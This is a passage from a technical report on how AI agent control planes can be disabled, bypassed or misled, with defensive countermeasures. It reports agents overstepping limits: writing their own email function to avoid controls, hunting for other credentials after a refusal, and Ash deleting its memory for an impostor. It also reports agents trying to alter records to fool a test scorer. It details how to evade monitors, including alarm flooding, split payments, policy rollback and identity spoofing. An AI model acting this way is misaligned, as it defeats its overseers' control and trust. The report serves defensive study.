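| No policies loaded | The default is "allow", so every action passes | Always load the policy files, and use strict mode, which denies whatever no rule allows |
| Permissive mode in production | The system allows all actions by default | Keep permissive mode for development and testing |
| Module imported but not configured | The system appears governed although no rules apply | Run the toolkit's diagnostic and audit commands to see what it enforces |

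Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard still shows the agent as "governed", and staff may not notice the mistake for a long time because the agent works without ever being refused.

Under the May draft, the engine denies actions if it fails to load or parse a policy file, but it allows them if no policy is loaded at all. An attacker therefore gains more from removing the policy than from corrupting it, so a company has to make sure the files are present as well as unaltered. A crash could have the same effect as removing the policy if the engine restarts before the files are available. One safeguard is to hold agents at start-up until the engine has denied a harmless test action that the rules forbid, and to repeat the test during the day.

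The published documents do not show a change to the default for an engine with no policy. The April decision concerned errors, and the May draft still requires "allow" when no policy is loaded. Microsoft lists a start-up warning and a more accurate dashboard as work in progress.

In June, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* announced that the toolkit's next version would adopt a new policy layer that fails closed if it cannot process a policy, its evidence or its verdict. The software's documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, also calls the layer "fail closed" and assigns it to version 5.0. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's overview, still describes the toolkit as a public preview and covers releases only up to 4.1.0.

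The May draft fails closed on errors but still allows everything when it has no policy, so the label "fail closed" does not guarantee that a missing policy blocks actions. A company should itself set the default to "deny", as Microsoft does in an example policy for .NET developers, and test an empty configuration after every upgrade.

### A stolen operator token

GitHub's official advisory, *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), documents an attack on the settings of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run programs on someone else's machine. OpenClaw's control interface accepted a gateway address from a link without validating it, connected automatically, and sent the user's stored login token to that address. Whoever received the token had operator-level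 access, so they could change the sandbox settings and tool policies and run code on the user's machine.

The Hacker News (2026) and CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover* report that the token gave an attacker enough rights to disable the prompts that ask a user to confirm commands. The advisory does not state this explicitly.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which makes the user confirm a new gateway address. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the vulnerability, gives the same cause and fixed version. CyberInsider cites a different advisory number and an earlier last affected version, so the official records are the better guide. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers demonstrated the attack, but widespread exploitation had not been confirmed.

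The fix stopped the leak, but the damage also depended on how much the token could do. A company can limit the damage by requiring a separate credential, or a second person, for any change that weakens a control, so that a stolen login alone would not be enough to remove the approval step.

Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-45001* describes a later OpenClaw flaw that did not require a stolen token. A prompt-injected model with access to an owner-only gateway tool could make lasting changes to protected settings, including the sandbox policy. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.20. Ending the agent's session does not undo such changes, so an operator has to restore the settings from a trusted copy.

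### Blocking a stop or revocation order

Suppose an operator notices that the purchasing agent is paying false invoices and orders it to stop. If the order is a message that the agent reads between tasks, a compromised agent can ignore it. The order must go through something the agent does not control, such as the service that issues its credentials, the system that runs its process, or the enforcement point. An attacker may also try to flood or cut that route, so stop orders should not share a queue with the agents' ordinary requests.

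The toolkit's kill switches, which Microsoft says terminate an agent immediately, can end the agent's process but do not necessarily end its access. The toolkit does not track an agent's keys and tokens, and Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit does not revoke them between tasks in a session. For example, an agent that needed email access for one task still has it during the next. An attacker who takes control during that second task could copy the token and keep using it after the agent has stopped. A dependable stop therefore has to revoke the credentials too. Microsoft plans to automate revocation when an agent changes tasks and meanwhile recommends short-lived credentials from an external service.

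Short-lived credentials limit the damage if an attacker blocks the order to revoke them, provided the issuing service stops renewing them when it loses contact with the operators. Suppose an agent can make two payments a minute of up to $10,000 each. With a ten-minute credential, it could make at most 20 more payments, worth up to $200,000. With a 24-hour credential, it could make 2,880, worth up to $28.8 million if the account held that much. However, an attacker who takes down the issuing service stops every agent that needs a renewal.

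The operator then needs to confirm that the activity has ended. An acknowledgement shows only that something received the order, and a compromised provider could send a false one. The control plane's own log may not be enough either. Microsoft says that the toolkit's logs include execution outcomes, but according to the limitations page, they record what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, without verifying what happened outside. For the purchasing agent, the operator should check with the bank that the old credential no longer works, that no transfers are pending, and that no new ones appear.

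The stop also has to reach any helpers the agent has delegated work to, and it may not reach agents run by other organisations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If the purchasing agent has already placed an order with a supplier's sales agent, the company can stop its own agent, but somebody still has to ask the supplier to cancel the order.

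### False alarms and false stops

An attacker with no access to the control plane may get it switched off by making it a nuisance to staff. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the company's 100,000 daily actions and catches all ten forbidden ones. Staff then receive about 1,010 alarms a day, of which ten are genuine. An attacker can add to the false alarms by sending harmless invoices that trip the same rule, until somebody disables the rule or the whole monitor.

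The case for this route rests largely on inference about how operators behave. The closest evidence is the "authority creep" that Joshi and colleagues describe in financial firms, where staff relaxed the controls without an attacker's help.

A defender can make it easier to silence one alarm than to switch off the check. Grouping alarms by sender turns a thousand suspicious invoices from one address into a single incident. An operator who has to suspend a rule should be able to suspend it for one supplier and a limited time, after which it comes back on automatically. The Microsoft draft also has an "audit" outcome, which allows an action but logs it for review. That may suit a rule that raises many alarms about low-risk actions, but a payment limit set to "audit" would let payments over the limit go through.

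An attacker who steals the authority to stop agents can use it to halt legitimate work, and one without that authority may be able to trigger an automatic stop. In the toolkit, an agent's trust score falls when it breaks rules, and Microsoft says the kill switch can terminate agents that do not comply. If hidden text in an invoice makes the purchasing agent repeatedly attempt forbidden actions, the control plane may block every attempt and then shut down the agent, which other staff need. Suppliers would go unpaid, and employees would have to finish the work by hand.

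Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do further harm. If the bank has sent a payment but the agent has not yet marked the invoice as paid, the agent may pay it again after restarting. The Microsoft threat model lists half-finished workflows as a threat and proposes compensation, which pairs each step with one that reverses or repairs it. For payments, it is safer to prevent the duplicate, for example by giving each invoice a unique reference that the payment tool will accept only once.

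Requiring two people to approve every stop would prevent some abuse but also delay emergency stops. A reasonable compromise is to let one authorised person pause a single agent immediately, and to require a second person's approval for a longer pause or one that affects many agents. The system should verify and record who gave each order.

A partial restriction also does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake. *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes new Microsoft controls for monitoring risky agents and limiting their access. A company could use these controls to block an agent from changing data while still letting it read, according to *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026). This would suspend the purchasing agent's payments but let the clerk keep using it to look up invoices. Staff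 may also be quicker to restrict an agent if a false alarm causes little disruption. But if they suspect that the agent is leaking data, they also need to stop it from reading data and sending messages.

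## How might a forbidden action get past the checks?

An attacker who cannot disable the control plane may still bypass it, either by taking a route that has no enforcement point or by combining actions that the rules permit. The control plane keeps running normally during a bypass, so a company may take much longer to notice one than it would an outage.

### Direct routes to the target

Many direct routes are leftovers, like the purchasing agent's old password for the bank's website. Excessive permissions have a similar effect. In Errico's example, a calendar tool has administrator rights over a company's whole Google Workspace, so an injected instruction could reach email and files through a login needed only for scheduling meetings.

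Agents can also create routes around the checks, even without an attacker. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that avoids the company's controlled email tool by writing its own function for sending email. Errico warns that an agent may respond to a refusal by searching for other credentials instead of reporting that it lacks permission. A purchasing agent that did this might find the old bank password.

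The main countermeasure is to make the target reject anything that does not come through the enforcement point. The company changes the bank password, keeps the new one in the control plane, and has the enforcement point attach it to each approved payment, so the agent has nothing to log in with. This works well for a bank account with one login but is harder for a database that staff, reports and backup jobs all use, because the company has to find every way in and close it to the agent. The agent could also still email a colleague who has her own login and ask her to pay.

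Complete mediation is much harder to achieve if the agent can run code. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an agent may start new processes, call a tool's interface directly or modify its own environment. They assume that the architecture intercepts every action, but they have not proved it. Even if the agent submits a script through the enforcement point as a single tool call, the policy engine may evaluate it as one action when it contains forty database queries and an upload. A sandbox could hold each of the script's system calls until the engine has made a separate decision on it, but Kaptein and colleagues consider connecting the two an open engineering problem.

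They also propose comparing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's definition with the registered one at the start of each task. This would catch a tool somebody added yesterday, but not a function the agent writes halfway through today's task. The purchasing agent does not need to run code, so the company can avoid most of this trouble by blocking it from doing so.

### Four places for the enforcement point

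AARM describes four architectures, which put the enforcement point in different places. Each leaves a different gap.

| Architecture | What it can observe | What it misses | What the company relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Tool calls that agents send through it, with their parameters | Direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands | Network rules that force tool traffic through the gateway |
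| Software development kit (SDK) | Calls from any code that developers have connected to it, plus the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory | Code paths that developers did not connect, and tools they add later | Complete and correct integration inside the agent's own software |
| Kernel monitoring | Every system call of a monitored process, such as opening a file or a network connection | The meaning of the action, encrypted content and the session's history | An intact operating system, and an agent that stays on the monitored machine |
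| Vendor integration | Whatever the vendor passes to the customer's policy engine | Tools without a hook, and any context the vendor withholds | The vendor |

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to pay $84,000 on an invoice for $8,400. A gateway can read the amount in the payment tool's parameters and block the transfer, but if the agent uses the bank's website instead, the gateway receives nothing. An SDK can compare the amount with the clerk's request, which a gateway can do only if the application passes that request along. A kernel monitor would detect the connection to the bank by either route, but encryption hides the amount, so the monitor could only block all connections to the bank or allow them all.

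Errico rates resistance to bypass as very high for kernel monitoring, high for a gateway, medium for an SDK and dependent on the vendor for the fourth architecture. These ratings are plausible, but they are judgements about the designs and haven't been tested. Among the first three, the harder a design is to bypass, the less information it has about why an agent is acting. Kernel monitoring has none, which is why Errico says it cannot meet AARM's requirements alone.

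The architectures work better together. In the purchasing company, a gateway could judge the payments while a kernel rule, which needs no information about payments, prevents the agent's process from connecting to anything except the gateway. Errico recommends this kind of layering, with the kernel as a backstop that blocks forbidden destinations. The layering still fails if the agent can start a job on a machine the company does not monitor, for example through a cloud service.

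Vendor integration is for agents, such as ChatGPT, that run entirely on the vendor's infrastructure, where the customer doesn't control the network, the code or the machine. Errico requires the vendor's hook to run before a tool call has any effect and to wait for the customer's decision. A hook that only notifies the customer while the call goes ahead would report a fraudulent payment without stopping it. The customer also has to trust that the hook covers every tool. If the vendor offers no hook, the customer can still put checks in front of its own systems, but not in front of the other services the agent uses.

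### Rules that depend on names

An action can go through the enforcement point without triggering the rule that should have stopped it. Suppose a rule limits the tool called "bank transfer", and a developer registers the same function again as "settle account". When the agent calls "settle account", the engine finds no rule for that name and applies its default. If the default is "allow", the payment goes through.

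Microsoft calls this tool aliasing and recommends two defences: writing rules with text patterns instead of exact names, and using strict mode, in which the engine denies any tool it does not recognise. Patterns help less, since one that matches the word "transfer" would miss "settle account". Strict mode would stop that call, but it also relies on names, so if someone replaced the program behind an approved name, the engine would still allow it. A company can close that gap by approving a specific version of the tool's code and checking its signature or hash, but it must then approve each update.

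Agent names cause the same problem. According to Microsoft, the Python and .NET versions of its toolkit use identifiers beginning "did:mesh", whereas the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use "did:agentmesh". A rule that restricts agents with the first prefix will not apply to those with the second, so a company that mixes programming languages has to write its rules for both prefixes.

A rule can also block one action but not another with the same effect. One of Errico's sample rules blocks database commands containing "DROP DATABASE", but a command that emptied every table would do much the same damage without matching the rule. Another denies outside email once the agent has read personal data, but it applies only to the email tool, so it would not stop the agent from uploading the data to a file-sharing site. Errico does not present these short examples as complete, but a company that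 writes its rules one tool at a time will end up with the same gaps.

Tallam calls the problem approval evasion when a rule requiring a person's consent fails to apply. For example, the purchasing company may require approval for any transfer over $10,000. If an agent instead sets up a standing order for the same supplier, that does not count as a transfer, so the finance manager is never asked to approve it.

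Tallam proposes attaching the approval to a capability, which is the right to have a certain kind of effect on a certain resource. If the approval rule covers "commit the company's money", then a transfer, a standing order and a prepaid card all trigger it. Somebody still has to decide which capabilities each tool needs, and a mistake there can again let actions through without approval. The capabilities also have to be fairly narrow. A command line can do almost anything, so an agent that uses one would need approval for nearly every command, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests.

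### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

The company's limit is $10,000 per invoice, but suppose a developer's code checks only the amount of each payment. The agent could then pay a $12,000 invoice in three parts, each below the limit.

| Payment | Amount | Per-payment check | Total paid on the invoice | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
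| Second | $4,000 | Allow | $8,000 | Allow |
| Third | $4,000 | Allow | $12,000 if paid | Stop |

The cumulative rule allows a payment of *x* only if *T* + *x* ≤ $10,000, where *T* is the amount already paid on that invoice. It stops the third payment, but the first two, totaling $8,000, have already gone through. A rule that looked up the full invoice amount would have sent even the first payment to the finance manager.

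Neither rule helps if the supplier splits the purchase across two invoices. The company could add up payments by supplier and month, but then a paper merchant with five genuine invoices for $3,000 each would reach $15,000 and trigger the rule, while a fraudster who trades under two company names might not. Every cumulative rule has to specify what it adds up and over what period, and an attacker who learns these details can work around it. The company can make this harder by running several totals at once, but this would also interrupt honest suppliers more often.

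Kaptein and colleagues generalise the idea to any rule that depends on what the agent has done before. In their framework, a policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ),

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path (the steps it has completed in this task), *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share. The function returns a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that considers only the agent and the type of action. It can forbid all outside email, but it cannot forbid outside email only after the agent has opened a confidential file.

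One policy scores an agent's proposal to send something outside the organisation by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered by the highest level on the scale. On a scale that runs to 5, an agent that has read a level-4 document gets a score of 0.8 for an external email. The score would have been zero if the agent had proposed the same email before reading anything sensitive.

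The engine then combines the policies' scores into *v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ), the probability that the action violates at least one policy. The organisation decides which values of *v* let the action proceed, which pause it for a hint or a person's approval, and which end the task. For a hard limit such as the $10,000 cap, the policy can return 0 or 1.

### What it costs to keep a history

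Rereading a long history before every action would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues keep a short summary of it. The summary might contain the highest sensitivity level so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps. The purchasing company could add the total paid on each invoice. The engine updates the summary in constant time after each step, and the time it needs for a decision grows in proportion to the number of policies. Kaptein and colleagues expect this work to add little to the time the language model takes, but they report no measurements.

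Tallam reports that, with 32 policy clauses, an implementation of the engine took about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average, compared with 100 milliseconds to several seconds for a typical agent action. However, the implementation only simulated the agent and the systems that enforce the decision. In a real deployment, working out how sensitive a document is could take seconds, and Tallam regards this as the delay to watch.

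Wrong decisions may be a bigger problem than computing time. Under the formula above, twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so the engine could block an action that scores low on every policy. The formula also treats the policies as independent, and if all twenty react to the same fact, 0.64 is far too high an estimate of the risk. Kaptein and colleagues advise running a new policy without enforcement first, to see what it would have blocked.

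They also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the scores. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of such actions turn out to be violations, but checking this requires a large collection of past paths that people have labeled as violations or not, and none exists yet. Their reference implementation, from the company Kyvvu, treats the scores as measures of seriousness, which is enough to decide which actions to look at first but not to estimate how many violations to expect.

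Sensitive data is also hard to track because a language model can summarise or reword what it has read. Errico notes that this makes it difficult to trace where an email's content came from. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit governs tool calls but not the documents and other knowledge that agents take in and pass on. The cautious approach is to treat everything an agent writes after reading a confidential file as confidential. This stops reworded leaks, but it also stops the purchasing agent from confirming a delivery date by email if it looked at a supplier's bank details an hour earlier.

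Taking away the dangerous permission is a milder response than ending the task. When Tallam replayed an attack in which an agent read confidential data and then tried to send a message outside, the engine narrowed the agent's permissions instead of shutting it down. With its permissions narrowed this way, the purchasing agent could keep reading and paying invoices, and a clerk could send the email.

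### Checking the plan before the first step

A check on each action can prevent a leak, because the harm occurs at the last step and the engine can refuse it. Such a check works less well against the three payments, because most of the money has gone before the total exceeds the limit. If the engine could examine the agent's plan, it would find all three payments and could stop the first.

Tallam identifies seven points at which a control plane could intervene, from the formation of a plan to the writing of the audit record, and considers plan formation the most valuable. But few agent runtimes (the software that runs the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls) expose that point, and some agents never produce a separate plan because the model decides each step as it goes. A control plane can always intervene just before a tool call takes effect, since the call has to pass through an interface.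 The availability of the points in between varies by runtime. In Tallam's view, a company whose runtime exposes only the tool call gets a fraction of the architecture's protection.

Tallam proposes either a standard interface through which runtimes would share their plans, or a method of reconstructing the plan from what the control plane can observe. Neither is available yet. Kaptein and colleagues suggest simulating how the agent might continue and scoring the projected path. But a language model could simulate a different continuation each time, and they want the same action in the same circumstances always to get the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

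For a predictable task, a company can get some of the benefit without any of this. It can make the purchasing agent submit a list of the week's payments through an ordinary tool call, check the list as a whole, and then release only the payments on it. For the $12,000 invoice, the list would show three payments to the same supplier under the same reference. This would not work for an agent that has to discover what to do as it goes. Even when the agent submits a plan, the company still has to check each action, because the agent might not follow the plan.

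### Authority gained through delegation

An agent can also get past a restriction by asking another agent to act for it. If the control plane considers only the permissions of the agent that makes the final tool call, an agent that isn't allowed to send email can have a helper send it, which makes the helper a confused deputy.

Tallam's remedy is to limit an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in its delegation chain. As a formula, this intersection rule is

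*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ.

Here *K*₀ is the permission set of the person who started the task, and *K*ₙ is that of the agent about to act. Suppose a clerk with {read, pay, email} asks the purchasing agent, which has {read, pay}, to deal with an invoice. The purchasing agent passes part of the work to a helper with {read, email}. The intersection of the three sets is {read}. The helper cannot pay because it never had that permission. It and the clerk can both normally send email, but the helper cannot do so for this task because the purchasing agent lacks that permission.

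Tallam also has a stricter rule, applied at the time of delegation, which lets each agent pass on only permissions it has itself. Because {read, pay} does not include email, the system would reject the delegation of {read, email} as malformed until somebody removed the email permission. If every delegation obeyed this rule, the intersection would always equal the last agent's permissions. Calculating the intersection is still a useful second check, since a helper may have obtained permissions elsewhere.

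Each permission also has an expiry time that a delegate can shorten but not extend. Whoever delegates the permission signs it, so nobody further down the chain can alter it unnoticed. Tallam contrasts this with OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, in which an intermediary can obtain a token with broader rights than it had.

Tallam's simulations suggest that software can apply this simple rule reliably, but the claim that it rules out the confused deputy goes too far. The rule works when the party without authority belongs to the chain, but whoever wrote a malicious invoice is outside it. If the clerk and the purchasing agent may both pay, the intersection of their permissions still includes "pay", and text hidden in the invoice can cause that permission to be misused. Errico describes a similar case, in which an agent with write access to a database reads an error message recommending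 that it delete a table, then deletes the table using valid credentials. Only a check on the action itself, such as a ban on deleting tables or a comparison with what the user asked for, would help there.

The rule can also block legitimate work. A company may want a junior clerk to check suppliers' bank details through an agent so that the clerk never has access to them. Because the clerk lacks access, the intersection removes the agent's access too. The company must then either give the clerk the permission it wanted to withhold or offer the check as a separate service that the clerk is allowed to use and that returns only "match" or "no match".

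### Permitted actions that the owner would not want

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, consider an adversary who never exceeds the agent's permissions. The adversary influences an agent through its inputs or environment and succeeds with an action α if

*R*(α) = Valid and α ∉ *I*,

where *R* is the ordinary permission check and *I* is the set of actions that the agent's owner intends. For example, an agent may have permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount. An attacker who persuades it to issue one within that amount, in a case where the owner would have wanted a manager to look first, has met both conditions.

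The AgentBound framework checks each action against three separate authorities. The first is the delegated permission. The second is a "behavioural constitution", a signed set of rules in which the owner states how the agent should use its permissions. The third is a contract describing what the action does on the target site, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. The agent must meet every authority's conditions, so if one requires a manager's approval and another requires the removal of personal data, it needs both. A manager's approval can satisfy a review, but it cannot extend the agent's permissions.

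Suppose somebody persuades the purchasing agent to pay a genuine $9,000 invoice two months early. This helps a supplier that is short of cash but puts the company at risk if the supplier fails. The payment is under the limit and the account is correct, so the permission check returns "permit". If the constitution requires review of payments made more than a week early, AgentBound holds the transfer for a person to review.

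AgentBound can catch an early payment only because somebody thought to write a rule about early payments. It compares each action with what the owner wrote down, so an attacker can succeed with an action that the owner would not want but the written rules do not forbid. Kaul and colleagues accept that the protection depends on the quality of the constitutions and contracts. A default of "review" for actions that no rule mentions would reduce this risk, but the owner would have to look at many more harmless actions.

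A forbidden action can also get past a rule that relies on information from the agent. For example, a constitution may require review when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, but Kaul and colleagues list manipulating the confidence figure among the adversary's methods. Where possible, rules should rely on facts that the agent does not supply, such as an invoice's due date in the accounting system.

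AgentBound also covers agents that run on a schedule with no user present. The owner signs a long-term grant that lets the system issue short-lived credentials at the start of each cycle, but the grant cannot authorise any action directly. The credentials are tied to the latest version of the constitution. If the owner tightens a rule during a cycle, the old version applies until the next cycle starts, which is a reason to keep cycles short.

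Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but report no results from it. The framework assumes that every action passes through it, so it does not address actions that bypass it. Its main contribution here is its definition of the adversary, which describes many ordinary frauds better than a definition based on exceeding permissions.

### Low-risk actions spread across several agents

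A history of one agent's actions doesn't show what several agents do together. If three purchasing agents each pay $4,000 on the same $12,000 invoice, each agent's record contains one unremarkable payment. Information can also build up across agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The reply may combine information from both sides, even though each agent stayed within its permissions.

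Their shared record Σ is meant for such cases. It lists which agents have read which kinds of data and which barriers now apply, and it could hold one running total per invoice for all the purchasing agents. But the engine must update it quickly. Suppose the company has paid $4,000 on the invoice, and two agents each propose another $4,000 at the same moment. Each check reads a total of $4,000, calculates a new total of $8,000 and allows the payment, so the company ends up paying $12,000. Kyvvu's implementation lets copies of the record disagree briefly, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. The engine can avoid this by reserving the amount before it releases a payment. This makes agents wait for one another, which is probably worthwhile for payments.

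Information also has to travel back along a delegation chain. If a helper reads a confidential contract and returns a summary, the engine should treat the purchasing agent as having read the contract too. Kaptein and colleagues would pass back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barriers that apply, but they have not settled how else a helper's record should affect the agent that called it. Errico considers the spread of attacks between agents only partly addressed. AARM proposes carrying the user's original request along the chain and limiting what delegated agents may do, but full protection would require common standards for tracing requests and verifying records between systems. If the next agent belongs to a supplier, the company may have no shared record with it.

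A limit on total risk is only a partial safeguard. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a budget for the expected number of violations across all agents. If 1,000 tasks each end with a score of 0.001, the total is 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.1 even though every task looks safe. But the three payments might each score zero and so add nothing to the total. The budget also counts only the score at a task's final step, so a task that sends a sensitive email and then updates a spreadsheet ends with a zero from their rule on outside messages.

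All of this is harder if agents deliberately stay below the thresholds. In March, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents do not plan around the control plane, though they called the assumption fragile. It has looked weaker since July, when many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to alter their records to fool the test's scorer. That behaviour is similar to planning around a control plane, although the scorer was not a policy engine.

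The company can put a daily cap on the bank account itself, which covers every payment, whichever agent makes it and whether or not the control plane has a record of it. The cap has to be high enough for the busiest day of the month, so a thief could still take a lot on a quiet day. There is no equivalent cap for information, because an agent can copy a customer list without reducing any balance.

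## How might the control plane be led to a wrong decision?

A policy engine can work exactly as designed and still allow a forbidden action, because its decision is only as good as the information it receives. In general form, the decision is

*D* = *f*(*P*, *I*, *A*, *C*, *E*),

where *P* is the policy, *I* is the identity behind the request, *A* is the proposed action, *C* is the context (such as the session's history), and *E* is the evidence offered in support, such as a purchase order. An attacker who cannot change *f*, the engine itself, can try to change one of its five inputs.

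Suppose the purchasing agent proposes a $14,000 payment that the finance manager has not approved. The engine should hold it for her approval. Each row of the table shows a change to one input that makes the same engine return "allow" instead.

| Corrupted input | What the engine receives | Why it returns "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A limit of $100,000 instead of $10,000 | The payment is under the limit |
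| Identity | The finance manager's login | She may make payments of this size |
| Proposed action | A transfer labelled as a move between the company's own accounts | Such transfers have no limit |
| Context | A session history with an approval she never gave | The rule only asks whether the history contains an approval |
| Evidence | Her genuine approval of a different invoice | The document has the right type and a valid signature |

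Anyone who can send the company an invoice can supply false evidence, though a false document may affect only one payment. Changing the policy usually takes an insider or a stolen administrator's login, but the change affects every payment until somebody notices.

### Changing the rules

According to AEGIS, an attacker can tamper with policies if the company stores them unsigned, does not audit their versions, or does not verify what it deploys. The attacker only has to alter the file that the engine loads, and may never touch the engine's server.

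*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes an agent whose rules an outsider could edit. A researcher persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" for managing a chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher kept control of the document and later added new rules. The agent then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. This agent had no policy engine and interpreted the rules itself, but an engine that loaded its policy from such a document would be just as exposed.

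The standard defence is for the policy's author to sign the file digitally with a private key, and for the engine to reject any file whose signature does not verify. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but someone who steals the key can sign any file. AEGIS therefore calls for a change log that nobody can alter and automatic alerts that show what changed, in addition to signatures and a second person's approval.

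As with stop orders, requiring two people for every change would slow down an urgent restriction. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for organisations that use autonomous agents, requires two signatures before anyone can raise a limit or add a class of permitted actions. It lets one authorised person lower a limit or withdraw a permission at once and notify the others afterwards. The justification, that a refusal creates no new security risk, holds for theft but not for sabotage, since a dishonest employee could use the fast route to stop every payment. The model does at least track how restrictions affect availability.

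It can be hard to tell whether a policy change is permissive. Deleting a prohibition allows more actions, and so does adding a rule that permits standing orders. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) warns that a new policy may allow more than the old one even if it has a later version number or additional rules.

Two honest people can also sign a policy that is too permissive because they overlooked something. Joshi and colleagues note that if a rule protects a list of record types, any type missing from the list stays unprotected until somebody notices. They would write the rule for a general class, such as health records, and have the engine determine which types belong to it. This covers new types if somebody classifies them correctly. They would also make the limit on an agent's autonomy part of the policy, so that raising it requires an authorised policy change. That would make gradual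 relaxation visible, but the people responsible could still approve every step.

A better check, proposed by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, is to run a fixed set of cases through the candidate policy before it goes live and list those that it newly allows, reviews or denies. The purchasing company could rerun last month's payments and ask for an explanation of each payment that the old policy held but the new one would release. The comparison only covers the cases in the set, so the set should grow after every mistake. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) does this for a policy that has allowed an unsafe tool. The repair tightens the tool's requirements and adds human approval, and the company then reruns the call as a regression test.

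### Bringing back an older policy

An attacker may be able to use an old policy instead of forging a new one. Suppose the company's January policy set a limit of $50,000, and its March policy cut this to $10,000. The January file still has a valid signature, so an engine that checks only signatures will accept it. The attacker might replace the March file with the January one, or an agent might name the January version in its request.

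The engine therefore also needs to know the lowest version it may accept, and it should keep that number where someone who can replace the policy file cannot change it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* gives each published policy an "epoch" for this purpose. If the March policy blocks legitimate payments, the company can return to the January rules, but it has to republish them under a new epoch and revoke the credentials issued under the March policy. Lowering the minimum epoch instead would let the engine accept old permissions that the company had withdrawn.

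An automatic recovery procedure can undermine this protection. If a policy file fails its integrity check, AEGIS rejects it and reverts to the last known-good version. This keeps the agents under some policy, but an attacker could damage the March file to bring back January's. The engine should therefore apply the minimum version to the fallback too, and hold all payments if no stored policy meets it.

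Permissions the engine granted under the old policy can also outlive it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* allows a system to reuse an earlier authorisation only if the policy version is exactly the same. This is safe but interrupts legitimate work. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Deny Without Disabling* when they tested what happens to proposals written before a policy change. They ran 240 evaluations for each of three methods, and in 120 of these the current policy authorised an action.

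| Method | Authorised actions completed | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the outdated proposal | 0 of 120 | 0 |
| Refuse it, explain the mismatch and allow one repair | 0 of 120 | 0 |
| Write the proposal from the current policy | 120 of 120 | 0 |

A version check can prevent wrong actions without ensuring that the correct ones are carried out. After a policy change, the purchasing company should have its agents draft pending payments again instead of patching the old requests.

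### Borrowed identities

Identity spoofing means claiming to be someone else, and it works when the control plane accepts weak evidence of identity, such as a name on a message. An attacker who passes as the finance manager gets her permissions without changing any rule.

*Agents of Chaos* describes an example from a two-week exercise that pitted twenty AI researchers against agents running on OpenClaw in a laboratory. The agents could use Discord, a chat service. One of them, Ash, belonged to a person named Chris and ran on the language model Kimi K2.5.

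A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information, and Ash refused. To impersonate the owner, the researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the user ID, which stays constant when the name changes, was not the owner's. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the mismatch it had found there. It accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same impersonation to make Ash email a fabricated accusation to its contacts.

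The case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities rather than estimating failure rates, and several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner. The software was at an early stage, and its agents could use tools without restriction and edit their own instructions. No separate control plane checked the requests, so the case is evidence about how an agent itself judges identity. However, a policy engine would make the same mistake if it relied on the display name to identify the requester.

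AEGIS cites another case from this study, a malicious broadcast, as one in which agents acted on injected instructions. But Shapira and colleagues report that the agent recognised the attempts and refused to comply.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, which they acknowledge works only on platforms with a stable ID. In the purchasing company, a login service should establish who the finance manager is, and the enforcement point should attach the result to every request. The agent should not be able to influence either step. The company also has to carry warnings across sessions, so that an account refused in one channel is not treated as new in the next.

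AEGIS recommends short-lived credentials that work for only one service, and connections in which both sides prove their identity with a certificate. These measures make a stolen credential less useful, but they do not help if the thief gets the login service to issue a new one in the manager's name.

### Using the same approval twice

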